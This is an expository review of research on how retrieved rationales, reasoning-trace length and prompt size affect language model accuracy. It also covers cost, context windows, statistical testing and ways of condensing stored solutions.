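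After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on prompts of at most 10,000 tokens, its accuracy on lookups after a math problem rose from 23.0% to 97.6% with short prompts and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones. The training included 2,000 examples of this kind of task, so the results on other tests are more informative. Qwen's average on RULER rose from 81.8 to 92.8. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.0 to 64.1 on classification from examples whose labels were random numbers, but got worse at summarizing (39.2 to 31.0).

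Averaged over all lengths, a version trained without the restriction on tokens scored 72.1% on the lookups after math, compared with 92.8% for the full method. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to quote, and the restriction added the rest.

A larger model may retain details better. Marjanović and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems and then repeat the fact. In the 70% of runs where it stated a fact first, it repeated the fact correctly nearly 85% of the time. That fact had no near-copies around it, unlike one line in a table or one formula among ten similar solutions.

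### Replacing old reasoning with a summary

If a model's own text interferes with its reasoning, removing some of it should help. Cao and Xie (2026) tested this in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve 64 separate multiplications, such as 730 × 74, in order. With its full trace in the context, the model got fewer than 5% of the last few right, though they were no harder than the first.

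The other methods cut the trace every 2,048 tokens. The model then continued from the original question and at most 256 tokens of carried-over text. The researchers varied only what that text contained.

| What the model keeps of its earlier reasoning | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 46.9 |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0 |
| The first 100 and the last 156 tokens | 70.7 |
| A summary by an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9 |
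| A summary by a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2 |
| A progress note written by a fixed rule, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5 |

Keeping only the last 256 tokens involves no summarizing, so its 27-point gain comes from the shorter context alone. The trained summary gained 8 points more. The untrained summary did slightly worse than keeping the last 256 tokens, partly because it often described only the current multiplication. The model then solved that multiplication and stopped, as if it were the whole task.

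The training needed no correct answers. The researchers let the model continue from its full trace, and then measured how much less probable each token y_i of that continuation became when a summary replaced the trace:

$$\Delta_i=\log p(y_i\mid \text{summary})-\log p(y_i\mid \text{full trace})$$

A good summary keeps these differences close to zero. The score gives most weight to tokens that are hard to predict from the last part of the trace, which trains the summarizer to keep earlier information that a plain copy of the last part would lose.

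Cutting suits the multiplications because no answer depends on an earlier one. On 220 competition math problems with a budget of 32,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.4% with its full trace, 45.0% with untrained summaries and 46.5% with trained ones. In Futoshiki, a number puzzle in which each step builds on earlier ones, the score was 45.2% with the full trace, 34.2% with untrained summaries and 46.1% with trained ones. In Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto marked squares, keeping mainly the latest tokens did slightly worse than keeping everything, and the kept text often left out where the marked squares were.

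Cutting also stopped many runs from repeating text in loops, which may account for part of the gain. *Free()* (2026) reports a similar effect in a much larger model. Qwen3-235B scored 0% on complex tasks that needed more than 80,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 50% when an added module regularly deleted redundant steps. Length may not be the only reason for the 0%, since models also tend to write most on problems they are failing. On competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces were longer on average when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

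Cao and Xie's prompts contained no rationales. If they had, the rationales would have stayed in the context after every cut, close to the new reasoning. Cutting the reasoning trace could therefore help a model return to a rationale, but it would not reduce competition among the rationales.

### When shorter reasoning is a good sign

Worked examples can also shorten reasoning by teaching the method. This is how Chung and colleagues explain why Qwen3-14B's thinking was 24% shorter with 128 geometry demonstrations than with 16, while its accuracy rose by 7 points. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) counted how often a 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model reconsidered its work on the AIME 2024 competition. Worked examples reduced the average from 414 times per problem to fewer than three, and accuracy rose from 10% to 43.3%. A model that reconsiders 414 times is probably stuck, so the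 examples may have broken a loop without teaching any mathematics. On an easier competition, the model reconsidered 102 times per problem with worked examples, compared with about 4 times when it was only told to reason step by step.

Higher accuracy alone does not show which explanation is right, because the two effects can occur together. The examples might teach the model a method while their length suppresses its checks, so accuracy could improve less than it should. A useful control is to replace the rationales with unrelated solutions of the same token length. If the model's reasoning shrinks just as much, the extra text explains the shortening, even if the rationales also taught a method.

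Recording where the first candidate answer appears is also useful. A model that has learned the procedure should reach that answer sooner, but in the Shakespeare experiment it came only slightly sooner, and most of the reasoning that was cut came after it. Counting hard problems separately also helps, since Rodionov and colleagues found that the accuracy losses were concentrated on medium and hard problems, and an average that includes easy ones could hide them.

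The most direct test reuses their resampling method. The designer takes a trace written with the rationales in the prompt, removes its ending, and lets the model finish it once with the rationales and once without. If the model keeps checking without the rationales and corrects wrong answers, the prompt was making it stop too early. If it checks for longer but reaches the same answers, the shorter reasoning was saving tokens without reducing accuracy.

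## How long a prompt can usefully be

A prompt's length is limited by the context window, by the room the model needs in that window for its own reasoning and answer, and by cost and delay, which both grow with the number of tokens the model reads. The fourth limit is the usable length, beyond which accuracy falls, and it can only be found by testing on the task in question. These limits can be far apart. A million-token window may hold over a hundred rationales on a task where accuracy peaks at three, while a small open model with a short window can run out of room for its answer after two or three.

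### How many rationales fit

In the AIME tests by Wang and colleagues, the average demonstration had a 6,142-token trace and a 751-token answer, so three took up about 20,700 tokens. Each demonstration's question probably added about 150 tokens, the average length of the test's own questions. The longest AIME trace had 13,813 tokens, and the longest GPQA trace had 14,969, five times the GPQA average. The team gave these lengths as a reason for using only one demonstration in its own method.

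The table shows how many rationales of different kinds fit in two sizes of window. In each pair, the first number is how many fill the whole window, and the second is how many fit while leaving 32,000 tokens free for the model's reasoning and answer.

| Rationale | Tokens each | 128,000-token window | Million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 trace and answer, AIME average | 6,893 | 18 / 13 | 145 / 140 |
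| Longest AIME trace with the longest answer | 15,571 | 8 / 6 | 64 / 62 |
| R1 question, trace and answer, GPQA average | 3,248 | 39 / 29 | 307 / 298 |
| Full solution from a dataset | about 1,000 | 128 / 96 | 1,000 / 968 |
| Distilled rationale | about 100 | 1,280 / 960 | 10,000 / 9,680 |

The number of items that fit in a context window is a poor guide to how many will help. In most of the experiments described earlier that had a peak, it came between one and 20 items. Twenty average AIME traces take up about 138,000 tokens, which is too many for the smaller window but only 14% of the larger one. Using 20 as the benchmark is generous to long traces, because the peaks near 20 came from labelled sentences of about 25 tokens each. With R1 traces, the models did best with none. But Qwen3-14B got its best geometry score from 128 solutions, which filled up to 131,000 tokens, so long prompts are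 not always bad.

Token counts also depend on the model. According to Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)*, a software vendor's guide that draws on Anthropic's documentation, Claude models from version 4.7 on split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones. On these models, a million tokens hold about 555,000 English words instead of 750,000. If mathematical text grows by the same ratio, an average AIME trace with its answer takes about 9,000 tokens, and about 110 fit in a million-token window. A designer who moves a prompt to another model should therefore recount its tokens.

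### Current windows and the room for output

The leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a one-million-token window for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same window for the previous version, released in September 2026, and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same limits for OpenAI's November 2026 model as for GPT-6 Astra. LLM Stats' *GPT-5.2* lists a one-million-token window and a 65,000-token output limit for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model from the generation before Gemini 4.

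LLM Stats also gives Gemini 3 Pro a "practical limit" of about 900,000 tokens, which allows for standing instructions, output and unreliability near the end of the window. But this limit is the same for every task, so it can't be the usable length for rationales.

The window can also depend on how people access the model. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.8 a million tokens when a program calls it directly, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 for chats with the same model.

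The Claude API returns an error when a prompt is longer than the model's context window. If the prompt fits but leaves too little room for the answer, the API accepts it for Claude 4.5 and later models, lets the model write until the window is full, and then returns a code that gives the reason it stopped. If a test doesn't check this code, it would count the unfinished answer as wrong, making it look as if the rationales had misled the model when it had only run out of space.

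A long prompt is unlikely to leave GPT-6.2 Astra too little room to reason, because its input limit always leaves 128,000 tokens free. The danger is real with small context windows. Under the 32,000-token cap in Wang and colleagues' tests, a model that reasons for 29,000 tokens, as Qwen3.5-27B did on olympiad problems, would have no room in its prompt for even one average AIME trace.

Agents fill the context window faster than single questions do. Newer Claude models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the context by default, and it counts like any other input. After a few steps, an agent's own thinking can take up more of the prompt than the retrieved rationales.

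### Cost and delay

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the model of that name. At these rates, reading three average AIME traces costs about 17 cents, while generating 29,000 tokens of reasoning costs $1.16. A few rationales therefore add little to the cost unless they change how much the model writes.

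Prompts with many traces are expensive. Anthropic charges its standard rate at every length, so filling a million-token window costs $8 per question on Fable 5.2. OpenAI doubles its input rate and raises its output rate by half for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. With 39 average traces and 29,000 tokens of output, a question costs about $3.31 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A fortieth trace takes the prompt over the threshold and raises the cost to $6.15.

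Caching lowers the price of the start of a prompt when the model has recently processed identical text. GPT-6.2 Astra charges $0.40 per million cached tokens instead of $8, and Fable 5.2 charges $0.20. A fixed set of 128 solutions, or about 131,000 tokens, costs $1.05 per question on GPT-6.2 Astra at full price and about 5 cents from the cache. Top-k retrieval loses most of this saving because it picks new rationales for every question. Cached tokens still count towards the window, and the model still attends to them, so caching does not improve accuracy.

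Caching matters more for an agent, because it resends its whole context at each step. Three average traces at the start of the prompt add up to about 620,000 input tokens over a 30-step task. Those tokens cost $4.96 on GPT-6.2 Astra at full price and about 45 cents with caching, including the cache-write charge. In Artificial Analysis's benchmark runs, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about 100 to 1.

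The delay before a model answers probably depends more on its reasoning than on reading a few rationales. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 took about 232 seconds to begin its answer and wrote about 103 tokens per second. If it spent nearly all of those 232 seconds writing its reasoning, it produced about 24,000 tokens before the answer.

### What long-context tests measure

A test of long prompts can require a model to find one fact, tell similar items apart, or combine many items. Results differ widely between these tasks, even for the same model at the same prompt length.

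The most common test of whether a model can find one fact in a long prompt is Needle in a Haystack, which hides a sentence in a long text. Models already scored almost perfectly on it when Chroma made a harder version in 2025.

MRCR tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. A long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Unblocked, a company that sells software to developers, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, scored 76% with eight such items in a million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 18.5%. The company says leading models average about 90% when there is only one item to find.

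GraphWalks tests whether a model can combine many items. The prompt lists the links of a large network, and the model has to follow them outward from a starting point and name every point it reaches after a given number of steps. An easier version asks only which points link directly to a given one. Both are scored by F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, quotes results from Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the harder version, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, and Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the easier version at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5, about 18 points higher than when it had to chain links.

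These models are all older than the current leaders. Anthropic's product page compares Fable 5.2 with other models on 14 benchmarks, from coding to robotics, but none measures how accuracy changes as the prompt grows. The closest result for Gemini is Gemini 3 Flash's steep drop in the retrieval study by Gollapudi and colleagues, though much of that drop came from the larger number of near-misses. Anthropic cautions that its models' gains on MRCR and GraphWalks "depend on what's in context, not just how much fits".

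A high score for finding one fact in a long prompt overestimates the usable length for rationales, because the planted sentence usually shares words with the question, while a useful rationale may share only its method. The surrounding text in such a test is also unrelated to the question, whereas top-k retrieval fills a prompt with passages that a search program ranked highly for it. Jin, Yoon and colleagues, in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, tested the effect of surrounding text by giving models one passage with the answer and a growing number of other passages, either random or highly ranked. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, handled random passages well but lost accuracy with highly ranked ones, and wrong passages from better search programs lowered accuracy more.

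Applying a rationale also takes more steps than repeating a planted sentence, and the prompt can interfere with each step. MRCR is more like a prompt of similar rationales, but it also requires only copying.

### Why the best number varies

Jin and colleagues also varied how many passages they retrieved for questions people had typed into Google. With e5, a strong encoder, the accuracy of all four models rose at first and then fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, a keyword search that found the right passage less often, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped slightly at the end.

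A simple formula shows why. Let R be the chance that a useful item is among the k retrieved, U the model's accuracy when it is there, and B its accuracy when it is not. Overall accuracy is then

$$A_k = R_k U_k + (1-R_k)\,B_k$$

Suppose that going from five retrieved items to ten raises the chance that the prompt contains a useful one from 80% to 84%, and that the model's accuracy is 70% with a useful item and 40% without one. If the longer prompt did no harm, overall accuracy would rise from 64.0% to 65.2%. If it lowered accuracy by two points in both cases, overall accuracy would fall to 63.2%. A strong encoder ranks the useful item near the top, so retrieving more items soon stops raising the chance of including it. The wrong items it retrieves are also closer matches, which lowers accuracy even when the useful item is present. A weak encoder still finds useful items at rank 20.

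The formula also suggests that stronger models should peak at shorter prompts if they can solve more problems unaided. With B at 0.60 instead of 0.40, the same increase in R adds only 0.4 points, so a very small loss cancels it. This is an inference, and a stronger model may lose less from a longer prompt.

The length of the reasoning chain also matters. In *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 13,000 short statements for each of 12 invented users and wrote questions that required linking two to ten of them. For example, to say which city Alice's husband works in, a model has to link the statements that her husband is Bob, that Bob leads David's department and that this department is in New York. Other statements mention Boston, where Alice works, and Chicago, where the department used to be.

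Accuracy typically rose as the researchers retrieved more statements for questions with short chains, but peaked at an intermediate number for those with long chains. Errors that build up along the chain may explain the difference. If extra statements lowered the chance of getting each step right from 97% to 95%, the chance of getting a two-step answer right would fall from 94% to 90%, and a ten-step answer from 74% to 60%. Long chains also need more statements, but beyond the middle of the range the harm from added noise evidently outweighed the benefit of retrieving more.

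The statements in these prompts averaged eight words, so the 20 that the researchers normally retrieved took up little more than 200 tokens. Length can hardly explain a peak in performance in prompts this short, but competition between similar statements can. The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter version did much worse in every setting, but the researchers did not report how its best number of statements differed. The steps in this experiment link facts, whereas the steps in a mathematical solution are inferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about rationales. It still suggests that a value of k chosen on easy problems may be too high for hard ones.

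### Measuring the limit on one's own task

The best number of retrieved traces depends on the encoder, the model and the problems, so a designer has to measure it. The first step is to choose a fixed set of questions with known answers and remove them, and any close copies, from the store, because a retrieved trace may otherwise contain the answer. The model version, effort setting and output limit should stay the same throughout, and the limit should be high enough for the longest reasoning.

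The designer then ranks the stored rationales once for each question and builds prompts with the top 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Each prompt contains everything in the one before it, so a change in accuracy comes from the added items. The test includes 0 because the best prompt may have no rationales. If the items stay in ranked order, their positions change along with the number of rationales, so it is better to draw a new random order for each question and repeat some runs with other orders to see how much accuracy varies.

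The neutral-text control described earlier is a parallel series of prompts that keeps the top rationale and replaces the others with fluent, unrelated prose of the same length in tokens. If accuracy falls similarly in both series, the usable length for that task is the point where the padded prompt becomes less accurate than the short one. The program should record each run's reasoning token count, cost and stop reason so that unfinished answers are not counted as wrong.

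The number of questions decides whether the results mean anything. Every prompt uses the same questions, so only those that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other help to tell the two prompts apart. If a share d of the questions changes in this way, and the true difference in accuracy is δ, the number of questions needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\delta^2}$$

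The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a change of five points, δ is 0.05 and n is about 3,140 times d. The designer needs about 310 questions if the result changes on 10% of them, about 470 at 15%, and about 940 at 30%. Testing each prompt on different questions would take about 1,400 questions per prompt to tell 70% from 65%.

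Many published tests are much smaller than this. On AIME 2025, five points is one and a half problems. The 187 shopping tasks used for ReasoningBank could reliably detect a change of about eight points if the outcomes of 15% of tasks changed. If the agent's randomness changed more outcomes, the change would have to be larger to be detected. The 479 geometry problems in the many-shot experiments are about enough to detect a change of five points.

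A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a real drop in accuracy. If 15% of 470 answers switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes, the measured difference in accuracy is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. A prompt with ten rationales could therefore score the same as one with three and actually be three points worse.

Such a test with 500 questions would cost about $9,200 on GPT-6.2 Astra, or half that at OpenAI's rate for non-urgent batches. With the seven prompt sizes and average AIME traces, the model reads about 141 million tokens, which cost about $1,130. The 3,500 answers cost about $4,060 if each takes 29,000 tokens, and the padded series adds roughly $4,000. A pilot with 100 questions reduces the cost by giving an estimate of d and showing which sizes are clearly worse, so that the full test can concentrate on two or three candidates.

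Choosing the best of seven sizes also makes the winner look better than it is, because the highest score is partly luck. The designer should therefore test the chosen size again on questions that weren't used to choose it, alongside the prompt with no rationales and the prompt with one.

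## Choosing, shortening and checking rationales before they enter the prompt

When accuracy peaks at a few rationales, a designer can still improve the prompt by choosing better rationales or shortening each one. The most direct evidence on shortening comes from Arabzadeh and colleagues, who changed only the form of the stored traces and kept the encoder and problem-solving models the same.

### Full traces, pieces and rewritings

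Their main test used the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, so each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points. With three full traces in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 78.3% to 73.3%, GPT-5 stayed at 86.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 53.3% to 73.3%. With three 512-token pieces of traces instead, GPT-OSS-120B scored 85.0%, GPT-5 91.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80.0%.

Cutting the traces into pieces changed the search as well as the length of the prompt. The encoder accepts at most 512 tokens, so it can compare a question with only the opening of a full trace. When the trace is cut into pieces, the encoder can find a useful passage anywhere in it. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the better search and how much from the shorter prompt.

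The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B with and without retrieval differ by only three or four problems, which could be chance. Arabzadeh and colleagues say they averaged eight attempts per problem, which should reduce the noise. But all their AIME scores equal a whole number of problems out of 60, which would be rare for averages of eight attempts, so the scores may be based on one answer per problem.

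Gemini's gain of 12 to 16 problems is too large to be due to chance, but it may not come from the methods in the traces. The researchers limited each answer to 16,000 tokens. In the one problem they discuss in detail, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval broke off mid-sentence. With three rewritten rationales in the prompt, seven of eight attempts were correct. The two rationales shown in the published example describe mistakes to avoid in other problems on sets, and neither contains the step that solves this one. The rationales may have helped mainly by getting the model to finish within the token limit.

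A small Google model rewrote every trace as a sheet of steps, a core idea or a list of likely mistakes. One example problem asks for n, given that the probability of getting at most one tails in n coin flips is 3/16. Its full trace is 3,867 tokens long.

The step sheet takes 391 tokens. It writes the probability as (1 + n)/2ⁿ, sets this equal to 3/16, rearranges it to 1 + n = 3 · 2ⁿ⁻⁴ and tries whole numbers until n = 5 works. It then rules out other solutions because the probability falls steadily as n grows. The core-idea version takes 526 tokens because it keeps all three passes of the condensing. The last pass contains only the instruction to convert the condition into that equation and search the whole numbers. The list of mistakes takes 630 tokens and includes assuming without proof that there is only one solution and forgetting the factor n in the probability of exactly one tails.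 All three versions still end with the old answer, 5, which a model could copy.

The table gives accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, in that order. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The last column is the average of the nine scores in each row.

| Three retrieved items | Average length of each | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3 / 78.3 / 86.7 | 77.3 / 70.7 / 83.8 | 45.1 / 57.9 / 57.4 | 67.8 |
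| Full traces | 1,641 words | 73.3 / 73.3 / 86.7 | 76.3 / 69.2 / 80.8 | 46.5 / 58.9 / 57.9 | 69.2 |
| Pieces of traces | up to 512 tokens | 80.0 / 85.0 / 91.7 | 79.3 / 71.7 / 84.8 | 48.0 / 58.9 / 60.9 | 73.4 |
| Step sheets | 239 words | 73.3 / 81.7 / 91.7 | 80.8 / 70.7 / 87.4 | 47.0 / 61.4 / 60.4 | 72.7 |
| Core ideas | 261 words | 83.3 / 83.3 / 88.3 | 78.8 / 74.7 / 86.4 | 45.0 / 60.9 / 58.9 | 73.3 |
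| Lists of mistakes | 454 words | 76.7 / 81.7 / 93.3 | 79.3 / 71.7 / 84.3 | 45.0 / 58.4 / 59.9 | 72.3 |

Pieces beat full traces in eight of the nine combinations of model and test and tied in the ninth, which is stronger evidence than any single AIME score. Full traces also lowered all three models' accuracy on GPQA, by two to six questions out of 198. On full traces, these results partly agree with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models lost accuracy on both AIME and GPQA.

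The case for rewriting is weaker for these three models. Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that rewritten versions consistently beat raw traces. The rewritten versions usually beat full traces, but plain pieces did slightly better on average than any rewriting. The best of the three rewritings beat the plain pieces in six of the nine combinations, but picking the best after seeing the scores favours rewriting.

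Rewriting helped smaller models more. On the MATH collection, pieces of raw traces changed the accuracy of four open models by between −2.5 and +2.2 points, while step sheets raised it by 6.8 to 13.6 points. Mathstral-7B scored 47.5% with nothing retrieved, 45.0% with pieces and 61.1% with step sheets. MATH is old, though, and the store may contain problems very similar to its questions. The researchers removed stored items that shared long runs of words with a test question, but this filter would miss reworded copies.

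Rationales from other stores greatly reduced accuracy on GPQA. A second store held 114,000 problems with traces by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 77.3% to 58.1%, a loss of 38 questions, when given core ideas from this store, and to 65.7% when given lists of mistakes. GPT-5 fell from 83.8% to 52.0% when given pieces of traces written by GPT-OSS-120B. Arabzadeh and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the traces and how well the stored problems match the test. However, three short passages seem unlikely to mislead GPT-5 on a third of its questions, so unfinished or unreadable answers may have contributed.

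Traces from Gemini 2.0's thinking model usually worked best, even for other models. GPT-OSS-120B scored 85.0% on AIME with pieces of Gemini's traces and 80.0% with pieces of its own, though this is a difference of three problems. By contrast, Chung and colleagues had found that models do best with their own rationales. On AIME, pieces of traces helped more than the final solutions the Gemini model wrote after thinking. With those solutions, GPT-5 scored 81.7%, five points lower than with no retrieval. On programming, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the final solutions (56.4%) than with the traces (48.0%).

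Rewriting the whole store in all three forms cost $64.74. The same number of tokens would cost about $7,700 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a small model makes sense for this job. With the best rewriting for each test, GPT-5's cost per question fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents, apparently because it wrote less, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's cost rose.

Arabzadeh and colleagues also tried one, three and five items per prompt on AIME. Three worked most consistently across models and rewritings, although one or five sometimes did better. They suggest that one item can leave out a useful step and that five add noise.

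Finally, they checked whether the three items in a prompt contradicted each other. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the sets retrieved for all 60 AIME problems in each of the three rewritten forms, and it found no contradictions in any of the 180 sets. Most sets offered different but compatible strategies, and in the rest the items supported the same strategy. The researchers call this an initial audit because it covers only AIME and relies on a model's judgement. It also does not check whether the rationales fit the new problem. The tap and fence rationales in the invented prompt would pass because each is correct about its own problem.

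### One cheat sheet for a whole task

Designers can also condense many examples into a single text. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to turn 100 or 150 worked examples of a task into a cheat sheet of the knowledge needed to solve it. Later prompts contained only this sheet and two examples that showed the answer format. They tested this on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

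Averaged over the eight tasks, the cheat sheet scored 90.0% with prompts of about 2,000 tokens. Including all the examples instead raised the score to 91.0% but took about 42,500 tokens, so the sheet kept nearly all of their benefit with 5% of the text. Eight examples chosen by similarity to the question scored 89.1%, and eight fixed examples scored 87.1%. Although GPT-4.1 wrote the sheets, they also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on most of the tasks.

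The researchers chose tasks on which the model scored more than a point higher with many examples than with a few, so that the examples would contain something worth condensing. Within each task, all questions follow the same rules, which one sheet can state. Competition problems differ in the methods they need, so a single sheet would probably help less.

A sheet can also contain a wrong rule. In one task, the model must decide which person a pronoun refers to, and sometimes the right answer is that the sentence is ambiguous. The sheet included advice to use world knowledge, so the model picked a person when it should have answered "ambiguous". When Honda and colleagues deleted that advice and told the model not to use such knowledge, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. The cause would have been much harder to find in a list of 150 examples.

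### Full solutions, short solutions and summaries

The best form for a stored rationale also depends on the model. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares full solutions, condensed solutions, and summaries that list the problem type, key constraints, subgoals, strategy and critical operations. The table covers DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with the model instructed to use at most five words per reasoning step.

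| Added to the prompt | Tokens added | Tokens the model wrote | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2,106 | 55.0 |
| Fixed worked examples | about 165 | 1,406 | 46.7 |
| One full solution | about 825 | 1,531 | 43.3 |
| One condensed solution | about 470 | 1,455 | 46.7 |
| One summary | about 470 | 2,117 | 61.7 |

The condensed solution and the summary added the same number of tokens, but their scores differ by 15 points, or about four and a half problems, so prompt length cannot explain the gap. The model wrote about 30% less after any worked solution and about the same amount after a summary. Perhaps it imitated the length of the solutions and stopped too early, whereas a summary gave it nothing to imitate.

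Zhang and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on school mathematics after training that made them leave out part of their reasoning. With five retrieved solutions in the prompt, full solutions beat condensed ones in 16 of 18 settings. Full solutions raised accuracy by more than 30 points when the models kept only a tenth of their reasoning, but changed it by less than 3 when they kept nine tenths. (Another table in the paper gives a gain of 22 points instead of 34 for what seems to be the same Qwen setting, so the exact sizes are doubtful.) The researchers did not test summaries in this experiment. Perhaps a small model that cannot write out the steps itself needs them in the prompt, while a stronger model needs only a reminder of the method.

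These gains mostly make up for the accuracy lost by restricting the model's reasoning. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.8% with normal reasoning, 43.0% with five-word steps, and 71.0% with five-word steps and retrieved solutions. The results give little evidence of how retrieved solutions affect a model that can reason at full length.

The best number of items was also higher than in the AIME tests by Arabzadeh and colleagues. On the same MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.2% with one item, 62.6% with 16 and 57.4% with 20, in prompts of at most about 4,100 tokens. Between 18 and 20 items, its reasoning shrank from 327 tokens to 226 and its accuracy fell by five points. The same experiment on science questions gives a rough idea of the noise. Its prompts stayed at about 493 tokens for every setting from three items to 20, so the runs were nearly repeats, yet accuracy ranged from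 62.1% to 67.0%.

### Notes written after the question arrives

All the forms so far exist before the new question, so they cannot take it into account. *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a summary written in advance with a note that a model writes for the current task. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked through 2,391 tasks from WebArena and two similar sets, one covering office software and the other everyday apps. For each task, a program chose one record from 623 successful earlier tasks, and the agent received the whole record, a summary of it, or a note written for the task.

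The note lists the procedure that still applies, the values the agent has to look up again, when the record is useful, and what to check before finishing. For example, a record of sending a file to one colleague might become a note to find the current recipient's address, send the new file and confirm that it arrived, without the old name and file.

The agent's average success rate over the three sets was 38.4% without memory, 47.9% with the summary, 51.6% with the whole record and 62.3% with the note. The note used about half as many tokens as the whole record, including the tokens spent writing the note.

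The summary did worse than the whole record, so shortening alone did not help. Whole records helped less as they grew longer. Records of 5 to 10 actions raised success by 18.4 points, while those of more than 35 actions raised it by 2.9. Notes from the same records raised it by 21.9 and 13.2 points, respectively. The tasks with long records were also harder, so length may not be the only cause.

Whole records also led to more copying. When the new task differed a lot from the old one, the agent reused an outdated value in 46.9% of tasks when given the whole record and 10.9% when given the note. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that comparing the two problems and extracting the method first makes an old solution less harmful.

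But Li and colleagues created the new tasks by altering the stored ones, so the store nearly always contained a suitable record. In ordinary use, an agent would more often receive a record that does not apply. The note can advise against using the record, but the experiment rarely tested this.

### What shortening and tight selection can lose

*Facts as First Class Objects*, a 2026 paper on long-term memory, argues that summaries lose exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first, because they favour general patterns. In a rationale, those details often decide whether the method applies. The invented tap rationale adds the two times because the second tap opens only when the first tank is full. Shortening this to "add the times" would drop the one condition that shows why the method does not fit the new problem.

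Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, measured this kind of loss in conversations. They had a model extract short facts and counted how many words of the correct answers survived. The facts lost 14.5% more than the original text did. Their system searches the short facts but links each one to the passage it came from, so that the program can add the original wording to the prompt. Removing those passages lowered accuracy. A store of rationales could work the same way, with the program searching step sheets and adding the full trace when a step is unclear.

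Repeated rewriting is riskier than rewriting once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task. At one step, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. This is a single case, but it is a good reason to add or edit individual items instead of rewriting them all.

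A text shortened for one question may not suit the next. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model keep only the sentences needed for the current question, about a quarter of the tokens. Accuracy on that question rose by 11.4 points, but such scores did not reliably show how well the shortened text served later questions. A version shortened for one task should therefore not replace the original in the store.

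Very general lessons may have little effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, gave agents both raw records of earlier tasks and condensed lessons from them. Removing or replacing the records lowered success on most tasks, but corrupting the lessons or swapping in unrelated ones usually changed almost nothing. Larger models showed the same pattern. Among shopping tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed without lessons but failed with them, it was distracted from the goal in 45% of cases, relied on a wrong assumption from the lesson in 32%, and jumped to a conclusion in 23%.

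These results are evidence against making a rationale as short as possible. *REM* (2026), a memory system for programming agents, aims for something between a raw record of a task and a set of separate facts. A raw record runs to tens of thousands of tokens, mostly about abandoned attempts, which makes it hard to find and leaves less room for the agent's own reasoning. Breaking it into separate facts removes the irrelevant material but also loses the order and connections between the steps of the solution. The step sheets by Arabzadeh and colleagues keep that order, which may be why they helped small models so much.

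Selecting too few items can also leave out the one the model needs. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, tested a memory that received ten one-line facts, kept the latest five and gave a model the three that best matched a question. The model answered 63.7% of 300 questions wrongly. In about five of every six failures, the necessary fact had not reached the model. In another experiment in the paper, every such loss occurred because the memory had already discarded the fact, so a better search could not have found it.

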